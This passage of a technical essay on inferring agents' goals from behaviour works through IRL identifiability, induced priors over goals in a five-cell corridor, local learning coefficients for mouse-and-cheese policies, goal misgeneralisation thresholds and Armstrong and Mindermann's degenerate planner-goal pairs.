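One response is to average over the goals that fit the observed behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) does this with a prior over rewards that favours no deterministic policy over any other. For an optimal demonstrator, the average is a reward of 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator did in each state it visited, and 0 for doing anything else there. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow keys in a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that planned with the average reward tried to replay the demonstrator's key presses. So without some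 further preference among goals, inferring a goal was little more than copying the policy.

Places the agent never visits are another source of harmful ambiguity. If an observer sees only the routes an optimal agent takes, the rewards elsewhere can be almost anything, as long as the agent could not get more reward by leaving those routes.

### What several environments can settle

Watching the same agent in more than one environment removes much of the ambiguity about its goals. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new route shows that it values y too. In another layout, the agent settles for y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which gives some idea of how much it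 values y relative to x.

Amin and Singh then ask how many environments it would take if the experimenter could build any environment. To compare two states, the experimenter builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state. A single environment can compare half the states with the other half in pairs, so each round halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then gives the agent a choice in each remaining state between staying there and a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent shows where the state lies between worst and best, and the experimenter can do this for all the states at once. The number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted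 error. For 100 states and an error of one part in a thousand, about two dozen would be enough. No number of environments can rule out the zero reward, because any behavior is consistent with an agent that doesn't care what happens.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such control over an agent's surroundings. With a noisy agent, however, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer knows how noisy the agent is, and sees its full policy under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics or two different discount factors, at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that one environment is never enough in this setting. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut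 and colleagues choose from a fixed set of environments. Their method tries each one to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about what is still uncertain. It can't learn anything about the reward that no environment in the set reveals, but it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

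All these results assume that the observer knows the planner. The agent must be optimal, or noisy in a known way, and it must understand its environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer who knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs may be unable to predict what it will do. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to get the best results for patients, and it has learned exactly how each treatment turns out. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI has seen so far. One predicts that the first treatment will succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

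The trained mouse's policy, π, already contains much of the evidence we could get from other environments. Because the mouse sees the walls, anyone who knows all of π knows how the mouse would act in every layout. A change the mouse can't see, such as reversed controls, doesn't alter π, so the mouse will make the same choices in response to the same images unless further training changes its weights.

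### The induced prior

An *attribution rule*, q(R|π), says which goals R a policy π counts as pursuing, and with what weight. Applying it to a prior over policies gives the *induced prior over goals*:

P(R) = Σ P(π) q(R|π),

where the sum runs over all policies. Each policy divides its own probability among goals in the proportions that q lays down, and a goal's probability is the total it receives. If the weights for some policy add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the policy pursues none of the goals considered. After training, the same formula applies with P(π) replaced by the probability of π given the training data.

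The network supplies P(π), but q has to come from a view about what it means to pursue a goal. The formula therefore shows how much a simplicity bias in the network can contribute to a conclusion about goals.

A prior over policies can contribute a good deal to a prior over goals when two goals imply different behaviour somewhere, even if only outside training. A competent pursuer of R_cheese and a competent pursuer of R_corner behave differently when the cheese moves away from the corner, so the two goals get their probability from different policies. If the policies that head for the corner have 1,000 times the total weight of those that head for the cheese, a rule that treats the two goals alike will make R_corner 1,000 times as probable as R_cheese.

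When two goals imply the same behaviour everywhere, only q can separate them. R_corner and R_corner plus a bonus for getting warmer get their probability from exactly the same policies, so P(π) cannot favour either. A q that gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions would favour the plain R_corner, but that preference would come from q, not from the network's bias.

### A corridor of five cells

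A mouse in a corridor of five cells illustrates both parts of the formula. The cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a policy assigns L or R to each, so there are 32 policies. LLLLL goes left from every cell, and RLLLL goes right from cell 1 and left from the rest. If the mouse walks into an end wall, it stays where it is.

Suppose the prior favours simple policies by dividing a policy's weight by four for each switch between neighbouring cells. LLLLL has no switches and a weight of 1, RLLLL has one switch and a weight of 1/4, and LRLRL has four switches and a weight of 1/256. A factor of four corresponds to two bits, the number needed to specify which of the four boundaries between cells a switch occurs at.

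There are five goals, of the form "reach cell k in the fewest steps". A policy fits the goal if it goes right from every cell left of k and left from every cell right of k, whatever it does in cell k. Only six policies fit at least one of these goals.

| Policy | Weight | Goals it fits |
|---|---|---|
| LLLLL | 1 | cell 1 |
| RLLLL | 1/4 | cells 1 and 2 |
| RRLLL | 1/4 | cells 2 and 3 |
| RRRLL | 1/4 | cells 3 and 4 |
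| RRRRL | 1/4 | cells 4 and 5 |
| RRRRR | 1 | cell 5 |

The six weights add up to 3, out of about 4.88 for all 32 policies. Let q split each of these six policies evenly among the goals it fits, and exclude the other 26, which fit none. Cell 1 receives all the weight of LLLLL and half that of RLLLL, which makes 1 + 1/8, or 37.5% of 3. Cell 5 receives the same share by symmetry. Each inner cell receives half the weight of each of two policies with weight 1/4, for a total of 1/4, or 8.3%.

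The five goals are equally long to state, since they differ only in a number from 1 to 5. A simplicity prior directly over the goals would give each 20%. The induced prior makes an end cell 4.5 times as probable as an inner one, because the mouse can reach an end by repeating one action.

Converting a prior over goals into a prior over policies also produces a bias. If each goal has a probability of 20% and the mouse flips a coin to decide what it does in the goal cell, LLLLL has a probability of 10% and RLLLL, which serves two goals, has 20%. The network's prior made LLLLL four times as probable as RLLLL, but here it is half as probable. Lazzati and Metelli found the same kind of bias in a prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, because such a prior can make some policies more probable than others. Being neutral about goals and being neutral about policies are different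 assumptions, and so are favouring simple goals and favouring simple policies.

Changing q changes the prior over goals, even with the same P(π). Suppose "pursuing cell k" means spending as much time there as possible. A mouse in cell 1 can stay there by pushing against the wall, so RLLLL, which keeps moving the mouse out and back, no longer fits cell 1 and counts entirely towards cell 2. The shares become 33.3% for each end cell, 12.5% each for cells 2 and 4, and 8.3% for cell 3.

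The result also depends on which goals are listed. If the list includes the zero reward, which fits all 32 policies, and q again splits each policy's probability evenly among the goals that fit it, indifference becomes the most probable goal, with 66% of the total. Listing every possible goal and weighting them equally wouldn't help, because no probability distribution is uniform over the unlimited range of possible rewards.

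Now let q admit a second planner, one that minimises reward, and add the goals "avoid cell k", each of which reverses the sign of a reward for being in cell k. A minimiser that tries to avoid cell 1 behaves exactly like a maximiser that tries to reach it, and a minimiser that tries to reach it behaves exactly like a maximiser that tries to avoid it. So if q treats the two planners alike, "reach cell 1" and "avoid cell 1" tie, whatever the network's prior. To break the tie, q has to favour one planner over the other. (Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if q admits every planner, any goal fits any policy.)

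Training does not break this tie, but it does affect goals that imply different behaviour. Suppose the mouse always starts in cell 3 during training and earns reward by reaching cell 1 as fast as possible. Training then establishes only that the mouse goes left from cells 3 and 2. Eight policies do this, with a total weight of 125/64, or about 1.95.

| What the policy is optimal for | Policies | Share |
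|---|---|---|
| Reaching cell 1 | LLLLL, RLLLL | 64% |
| Reaching the nearest end | LLLRR, LLLRL, RLLRR, RLLRL | 20% |
| Neither | LLLLR, RLLLR | 16% |

The policy LLLLL alone has a probability of 51.2%. Cell 3 is equally far from both ends, so going left from there fits "reach the nearest end" as well as "reach cell 1". The two goals require different moves in cell 4, which the mouse never visited in training. Its behaviour there depends on the prior over policies, which makes continuing left more likely because going right would require a switch. The resulting odds of 3.2 to 1 in favour of cell 1 do not depend on the length of either goal.

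Even the 64% depends partly on q. RLLLL, which contributes 12.8 percentage points of it, is also optimal for reaching cell 2. If q splits those points evenly between the two cells, cell 1 gets 57.6% and cell 2 gets 6.4%.

The 16% that fit neither goal may still pursue another one. LLLLR, for example, goes left from everywhere except cell 5, where it stays. This is the optimal policy for a mouse that earns 1 point for each step that ends in cell 1 and 0.77 for each step that ends in cell 5, with a discount factor of 0.9. From cell 5, staying put is worth 7.7 points and walking to cell 1 is worth 7.29. From cell 4, stepping into cell 5 and staying there is also worth 7.7, but walking to cell 1 is worth 8.1. If q includes this goal, which rewards both ends of the corridor, 12.8% of the probability moves to it from "neither", with no change to the network.

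## Why a short goal can need a complex policy

In the corridor, five equally long goals got unequal probabilities because some of them suited shorter policies. How tightly a goal's length constrains its policy's length depends on the earlier inequality between policy, planner and goal. It helps to write out the environment separately. Let M be a program that simulates the environment, so that it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Let p be a general-purpose planner that can work out how to score well in any environment it can simulate. Then

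K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(p) + K(M) + c.

This holds because, as before, running the planner on the goal yields the policy. The only difference is that the planner now calls M to compute where actions lead. If p and M are fixed, a policy's length exceeds its goal's length by at most a constant number of bits.

That fixed number can be large, because the environment may hold a lot of information. Suppose a mouse must pass through 100 rooms, each with two identical doors, and a coin flip decided which door in each room leads on. "Reach the last room" is a short goal, but the policy has to contain the results of all 100 coin flips, which take about 100 bits. If the doors had signs, the mouse would get that information from its input, and the policy could be "follow the signs".

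The inequality does not limit how long a goal can be when its optimal policy is short. The policy "always press left" needs neither a planner nor a goal, and it can be optimal for goals of any length. For example, the rewards in the corridor's cells could fall from left to right, with a thousand random digits in each reward. Pressing left would still be the best move everywhere, since every step left leads to a better cell, but the goal would take thousands of bits to write down.

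### Chess and the cost of computing

The goal of checkmating the opponent takes one sentence to state, and the rules of chess take a few pages. The planner can also be short. It lists every way the game could continue, scores the endings, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. The goal, rules and planner together make a small program that plays perfect chess. The perfect policy therefore has a short description, because description length counts only the bits in a program and not the time it takes to run. But nobody can run this program. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a game of 80 moves, counting both sides, can go in about 10^118 ways.

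A network's size fixes how much arithmetic it does between seeing a position and choosing a move, so its weights have to store judgements that take the place of search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes naive search in chess as intractable and memorising positions as futile even at scale. The leading engines of the time combined search with learned judgements. Leela Chess Zero, for example, guides its search with a network's estimates of how good a position is.

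Large networks can play chess surprisingly well without any search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Ruoss and colleagues reached grandmaster strength by training transformers to approximate a strong engine. The paper's own model, CF-240M, finds the only drawing move in a position that depends on a fortress, a defensive set-up the attacker can't break. But it takes a very large network to approximate a policy that a small program could specify exactly.

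Strictly speaking, even the network's policy has a short description. Leela Chess Zero builds on AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. A program containing the rules, the training procedure and a starting number for the random choices could, in principle, repeat such training and print the network's moves. That program would be far shorter than a list of the weights. So K doesn't measure how hard a policy is for a network. Perfect chess resembles the digits of π in this respect, which the Oxford group also had to set aside in its argument.

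Feng and Zhong (2023) proved in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that such a gap exists in a game they built for the purpose. The agent sees a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and n clauses, such as "A or B or not C". On its first move it can give up and take half a point. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and gets a full point if every clause is true.

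Circuits with a fixed number of layers, and a size that grows only as some power of n, can compute the reward and the effects of each action. Choosing the first move is much harder. The agent should play on only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, and deciding this is *NP-complete*, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no network within the same limits on layers and size can always get the first move right. A program of a few lines can still describe the policy exactly by trying every setting, though with 100 variables there are about 10^30 of them.

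Other short goals have simple policies. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example in which an agent sees a row of bits, flips two of them at each step, and earns a reward when all of them are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can succeed only if it starts with an even number. A circuit with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to compute whether the number is odd or even, so it must be very large to calculate the value of a position. The policy is still simple, because the agent only has to keep flipping pairs of 1s. A policy's complexity depends on the environment and on what the network can compute easily, and neither can be inferred from the length of the goal.

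### A mouse in an open grid

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured how complex a network's policies are for the mouse and the cheese. They simplified the maze from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* by removing its inner walls, leaving an open 11 by 11 grid. The mouse can be in any of the 121 squares and the cheese in any of the other 120, which gives 14,520 states. That is few enough to calculate exactly a policy's *regret*, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

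The mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the point loses value with each step. At a discount factor of 0.98, a ten-step detour reduces its value by about 18%. The cheese is at a random place in the grid in a share α of the episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. Elliott and colleagues trained a network with 15 convolutional layers using REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them.

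For intermediate values of α, the agents stayed with one kind of policy for a long stretch of training and then switched fairly quickly to another, rather than improving steadily. A typical run went through three kinds of policy.

Early on, the mouse steps up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees and wherever it is. This gets it to the corner eventually, but once it reaches the top row, half its steps push against the wall, so it takes on average twice as many steps as necessary to cover the remaining distance.

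Later the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner, and takes the cheese if it can do so on the way. To do this, it must know where it is, but it needs to know where the cheese is only when the mouse is directly below the cheese or directly to the right of it. From those places, it must go straight toward the cheese or it will miss it. If the cheese is anywhere to the right of the mouse or below it, the mouse never gets it.

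Finally the mouse goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is.

The middle policy doesn't always appear. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 combinations of α and the discount factor. With α at 0.6 or 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agents went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese. Delay reduces the value of a reward less at that discount factor, so an agent gains less by replacing its drift with an efficient route to the corner.

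### Measuring complexity by volume

Elliott and colleagues measured the complexity of these policies with the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, which comes from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It applies to a particular setting of a network's weights. Take all the nearby settings whose regret is within some small tolerance ε of that setting's regret. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this set, and apart from a logarithmic factor it shrinks as

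V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the LLC. A low value means that the network can get almost the same result with many different weights nearby.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two small examples, which use a loss in place of regret. In the first, the model has a single weight w and its loss is w². The weights with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. The second model has two weights, a and b, and a loss of a²b². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross. Here λ is still 1/2, whereas it would be 1 if both weights had to take exact values. More generally, d weights that all need exact values give λ = d/2, and redundancy among the weights lowers it.

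Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, where λ is the LLC, so it takes λ more bits to single out the good weights. This makes the LLC a kind of description length. But the description is in the language of the network's architecture and specifies weights rather than functions, so two networks with the same policy can have different LLCs. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) uses the LLC to connect a program's internal structure with how a Bayesian learner finds it.

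The LLC can't be computed exactly for a network this large, so Elliott and colleagues estimated it by adding noise to the trained weights over thousands of small steps and recording how much the regret rose. The figures are averages over 25 agents trained with α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98.

| Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift up and left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Head for the corner, taking cheese on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
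| Go to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimates jumped whenever the agents changed policy. During the last stage, the estimates slowly fell although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that training was finding simpler ways to compute the same policy. The overall size of the weights rose smoothly throughout training, even when the policy changed, so it would have been a poor guide to the complexity of these policies.

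"The mouse is on the top left square" and "the mouse is on the cheese's square" are about equally short goals, so with the same planner and environment, the inequality gives almost the same upper limit for the two policies' description lengths. Both policies are also short as programs. In an open grid, a few lines of code that compare the mouse's coordinates with the cheese's are enough to reach the cheese. But in this network, the cheese policy has an LLC 2.6 times as high as the corner policy, probably because the corner policy depends mostly on the mouse's position, which has 121 possible values, while the cheese policy has to combine two positions correctly across all 14,520 states. The corner policy's LLC of 126 might well be lower if the agent ignored the cheese entirely, since the measured policy uses the cheese's position a little.

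### Trading regret against complexity

The LLC matters because it helps determine which policy a Bayesian learner prefers. Suppose that, after n episodes, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by e^(−nG), where G is the regret. (In practice it has to estimate G from the episodes.) Consider the settings near some solution with regret G. Those whose regret is higher than this by much more than 1/n lose almost all their probability. The ones that remain occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), from the formula for V with ε = 1/n. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nG) n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*,

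F = nG + λ log n,

and the learner favours the region where F is lowest. The statistician Sumio Watanabe proved a formula of this kind for models that predict data, and Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning.

As in Marty and colleagues' model, complexity counts for most when there is little data, so a simple policy with high regret can win at first and lose later. If the simpler policy has δG more regret than its rival and an LLC that is δλ lower, the two are level when n δG = δλ log n. The switch therefore comes at the n* that satisfies

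n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

In this grid, a mouse that only ever moves up and left misses a randomly placed cheese 17 times out of 24. With α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, it earns about 0.37 points less per episode than a mouse that goes to the cheese. The two policies' mean LLCs differ by about 203. Dividing this by the difference in reward gives about 540, which puts n* at roughly 4,600 episodes. The estimate is rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms and the LLC estimates vary widely, but it shows how a learner can favour the corner for thousands of episodes even though the corner policy fails in more than 40% of them. Elliott and colleagues note that an agent whose training stopped at that stage would have looked misaligned to a designer who wanted it to find the cheese.

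This theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, but the agents learned by gradient descent, and no proof connects the two. Elliott and colleagues used the theory to predict that, under gradient descent, regret would fall in sudden drops and the LLC would rise at each drop. Both predictions held in their experiments. Even for a Bayesian learner, the formula is accurate only when n is large, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats how large n must be as an empirical question.

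*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) gives a rival explanation for learning in stages, in which gradient descent produces the stages by itself. Training slows down near a *saddle*, a point where the loss is nearly flat but still falls in some direction. In the paper's two-layer example, the network at this point computes something that a single unit could compute, then moves on to a solution that needs two units. The same mechanism operates in several kinds of network, including convolutional ones. This explanation doesn't use a Bayesian posterior, so seeing stages in training isn't enough to show that the free energy formula explains them. The rise in the LLC is more specific evidence for the formula, but the LLC is defined at minima and the plateaus in training may be saddles, which Levine lists as an open problem.

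### When the cheese rarely moves

The corner policy's regret is proportional to α, because the policy fails only when the cheese is outside the corner. A smaller α therefore delays the switch. If the LLCs stayed the same, cutting α from 0.6 to 0.01 would raise n* from about 4,600 episodes to about 420,000.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for this kind of threshold in mazes with inner walls. They varied the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%. Agents with standard training kept going to the corner until the share reached about 10%. They also tested a version where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the competing goal was to go to the dish. In that version, agents stopped pursuing the dish when the share reached about 1%.

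Rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. If the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1, and only a share α of the mazes distinguishes the goals, then an agent that follows the corner perfectly loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible reward can therefore produce an agent that seeks the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this by training the agent more often on mazes where it had high regret. For an agent that ignores the cheese, these tend to be the mazes where the cheese has moved, so the method raises the effective α. With α at 1% before this adjustment, every version they tried produced agents that went to the cheese.

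At α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner. Both policies then have zero regret, so more training never produces a switch. Agents trained this way learn to go to the corner, as Langosco and colleagues had found in their mazes.

The LLCs of 126 and 329 may not explain this, because they are for α = 0.6. There, any change to the weights that spoils the route to a cheese in the middle of the grid raises the regret. At α = 0 such a change doesn't affect the regret, so more of the weight settings around a cheese-seeker count as perfect. The cheese-seeker's LLC therefore can't be higher at α = 0 than at 0.6, and it may be much lower. Whether it would still exceed the corner-seeker's is unknown.

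Elliott and colleagues estimated LLCs at α = 0, using agents trained at other values. The switch from corner to cheese often appeared in these estimates as a spike or a change of slope, even though both policies had zero regret at α = 0. But the estimates varied far more, both within and between runs, than those made at the α used in training. They don't establish which policy is simpler when the cheese never moves.

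So the preference for the corner is consistent with a simplicity bias, but no measurement has confirmed that it is an example of one. Levine poses the same problem for a one-dimensional world where a network can learn either to move right or to go to a coin. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the answer depends on how the input encodes the world, not on the random starting weights. For networks of finite width, the question is open even with just two neurons in the hidden layer.

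## Why simplicity alone admits degenerate pairs of goal and planner

A prior over policies gives a prior over goals only when combined with a rule, q(R|π), for attributing goals to policies, and the network doesn't provide that rule. A candidate rule based on simplicity is to list every planner-goal pair that yields the policy, halve a pair's weight for each extra bit in its description, and attribute to the policy the goals with the most weight.

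Armstrong and Mindermann studied this proposal for humans, without assuming that people are rational. They give the observer a perfect model of the environment and the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observation therefore could not resolve any ambiguity that remains.

### Any goal fits any policy

For every policy π and every goal R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, such as the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. If π is the policy of a mouse that always walks to the upper right corner, this planner returns π whether the goal is R_cheese, R_corner, or a reward for staying away from both. So knowing the whole policy doesn't rule out any goals, and it rules out only the planners that can't produce that policy from any goal.

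Unlike the ambiguity about the goal of an agent known to be optimal, this ambiguity doesn't shrink as the observer sees more environments, because the planner that ignores the goal can return the agent's behaviour for all of them.

A helper that guesses a person's goal wrongly can serve that person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, its shortfall on some goal is at least half the largest shortfall possible. Since every goal fits the person's behaviour, the helper can't rule that goal out.

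Results of this kind are called no free lunch theorems, and they are usually avoided with a simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for short descriptions need not remove a planner that contains a whole policy, even though such a planner seems as if it should be long.

### Three pairs that copy the policy

Their argument uses three degenerate decompositions, which one can build for any policy π.

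| Name | Planner | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent pair, (p_π, 0) | Return π, whatever the goal | 0 for everything |
| Greedy pair, (p_g, R_π) | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π) | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

A planner with a minus sign treats every goal as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs in the anti-greedy pair therefore cancel, and the pair yields π, since (−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

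Under the indifferent pair, the mouse that walks to the corner wants nothing but walks there anyway. Under the greedy pair, it wants to make exactly the moves it makes. Under the anti-greedy pair, it dislikes each of those moves and always picks the move it dislikes most. In each case, either the goal or the planner contains the whole policy, and the other is trivial.

### Why the copies are short

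To bound the length of these pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build them from any other pair that yields the same policy. They use six basic operations. One runs a planner on its goal to get a policy. Two more turn a policy into the planner p_π or the reward R_π, and another two complete a pair by attaching the zero reward to a planner or the greedy planner to a reward. The last reverses the sign of both halves. Chained together, they give

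(p, R) → π → p_π → (p_π, 0)

(p, R) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π) → (−p_g, −R_π).

Each step is a short program in any ordinary programming language. For instance, the greedy planner loops through the actions and stores the best one so far.

A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these constructions, nor the sign reversal on its own, can add more than c bits to the shortest description of any pair. Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, because the new pair can be described by describing the old one and adding instructions for converting it. The size of c therefore matters, but Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure and call a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively low enough.

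The proof is then brief. Let K_min be the length of the shortest pair that yields π. Converting that pair into the indifferent pair adds at most c bits. The indifferent pair also yields π, so it can't be shorter than K_min. Hence

K_min ≤ K(p_π, 0) ≤ K_min + c,

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The mouse that goes to the cheese shows why copying adds so little complexity. Suppose its shortest pair consists of a path-finder and R_cheese. The indifferent planner can be the program "ignore the goal you are given and find the shortest path to the cheese". This is the original pair with a few words added, so the planner doesn't need a table of moves for every maze. The program still contains the path-finder and the cheese goal, but the definitions now count both as parts of the planner.

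NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018, but one referee complained in a published report that the constant c could be large, and that the result means little without an upper bound on it. This is a fair criticism of the formal statement. The programs involved are so simple that a c of thousands of bits would be surprising in any familiar language, but the odds still depend on whether it is five bits or a hundred.

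### Reversing both signs

The sign reversal also works on pairs that aren't degenerate. For any planner and goal,

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

so (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R). Reversing the signs twice restores the original, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other:

|K(p, R) − K(−p, −R)| ≤ c.

If the mouse competently pursues the corner, the negated pair describes a mouse that wants to avoid the corner and is as bad as possible at doing so. In the five-cell corridor, a simplicity prior over pairs can break the tie between "reach cell 1" and "avoid cell 1", but only by the complexity that two minus signs add.

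The negated pair is harder to dismiss as a trick than the other three, because neither its planner nor its goal is trivial. Its goal ranks outcomes in as much detail as the true one, but in the opposite order. Adopting that goal, −R, would also be about the worst mistake a helper could make, since it would then work directly against the person it was meant to serve.

### What the theorem leaves open

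For Armstrong and Mindermann, the true pair is one that agrees with human judgements about who is being rational and when. None of the above establishes that this pair is longer than the copies. It may be the shortest pair, or hundreds of bits longer. The conclusion that simplicity misleads about humans requires the true pair to be much longer than the shortest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

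A true pair of goal and planner must specify a person's biases in detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A true pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, it determines how far the person falls short of their own goal in every situation. This shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and it is the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

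That shows the true pair is long, but the policy is long too. It already contains every anchored bid, and the degenerate pairs copy the whole policy, including those bids. The true pair is longer than the degenerate pairs only if it contains information that isn't in the policy, such as which oddities are mistakes and which are tastes.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example of such information. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. They bid more for milk chocolate, which the announcer calls "sweet", than for dark chocolate, which the announcer calls "sour". Their bids also shift toward whatever random number the announcer has just mentioned. This shift could be a bias, or the bidder could enjoy naming numbers they have recently heard. The higher bids for milk chocolate could come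 from preferring it. But the bidder could also prefer dark chocolate and be swayed by the words, either as a bias or because the words change how much they enjoy the chocolate. Combining the two explanations of the shift with the three explanations of the higher bids gives six planner-goal pairs, all with the same policy.

Choosing one of six readings takes about 2.6 bits. If a person had a hundred independent quirks with six readings each, specifying the policy and a reading for every quirk would take about 260 bits more than specifying the policy alone.

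An experiment may not settle whether the bidder is biased or enjoys matching the random number. An experimenter could, for instance, let the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys matching it should ask for a low one, which makes a low bid pleasant, whereas one who knows about the bias should choose a number that cancels it. But Armstrong argues that the result could still fit a fully rational bidder with one more peculiar pleasure. Only someone who already knows how people treat money would find that explanation contrived.

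Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If different judges reach different verdicts about the same behaviour, the behaviour alone can't determine the verdict. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as suggestive, but not as proof.

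Let B be the function that gives the person's shortfall in every situation. These arguments all concern how many extra bits it takes to get B from the shortest description of π. Anyone with the true pair can compute both π and B, so the pair is at least about as long as the shortest joint description of the two. That is much longer than π alone only if no short program can get B from the shortest description of π. Suppose a person's behaviour really came from a planner attached to a goal, and the shortest description of the behaviour had the same form. Then B would take only a few more bits, and the true pair would be about as short as any. The variation among human judges makes this unlikely for humans but doesn't rule it out. The NeurIPS referee called the assumption strong and unjustified in the submitted version, then found the explanation in the reply convincing.

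Another objection is that the argument proves too much. The history of the universe can be split into laws and initial conditions, and some of those splits are degenerate too, such as an empty starting state with a law that everything then happens exactly as it did. Physicists still rely on simplicity. But they often want predictions, and every pair of laws and initial conditions that fits the history gives the same ones. Someone who wants to help a person needs to know the split between goal and planner, because helping means furthering the person's goal and correcting for their errors. The parallel is closer when physicists ask what would have happened under different initial conditions, because the answer also depends on the split.

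### Two agents in numbers

Suppose that c is 50 bits and the shortest pair for some policy takes 1,000 bits. One hypothetical agent is biased and has a true pair of 1,300 bits, while another is rational and has the shortest pair as its true pair.

| Length in bits | Biased agent | Rational agent |
|---|---|---|
| True pair | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Each degenerate pair | 1,000 to 1,050 | 1,000 to 1,050 |
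| Negated true pair | 1,250 to 1,350 | 1,000 to 1,050 |

For the biased agent, each degenerate pair is at least 250 bits shorter than the true pair, so a simplicity prior favours it by at least 2^250 to 1, or about 10^75 to 1. More data about the agent's behaviour can't change these odds.

For the rational agent, the simplicity prior favors the true pair over each degenerate pair, and over its own negation, by at most 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1. If copying the policy into the planner really adds 50 bits, the true pair is nearly certain under the prior, and calling the pairs "of comparable complexity", as Armstrong and Mindermann do, is misleading. If reversing both signs adds three bits, the odds against the opposite goal are only 8 to 1. The theorem is consistent with both of these differences in complexity, and with a tie.

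The three degenerate pairs also have a great deal of company. The indifferent planner yields π from any goal whatever, so (p_π, R) is a valid pair for every R, with a length of at most about K(π) + K(R). By the coding theorem, all the pairs that yield π have a combined weight of no more than about 2^(−K(π)). Dividing one by the other gives

q(R|π) ≥ 2^(−K(R)−c′),

where c′ depends on the language and not on the policy or the goal. The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the probability that a simplicity prior gives R before anyone has looked at the agent. Watching the agent can therefore raise a goal's probability a great deal, but it can lower it only by a fixed factor. If q comes from the length of pairs, "avoid the corner" always keeps some probability for a mouse that has never done anything but run to the corner.

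### From humans to trained networks

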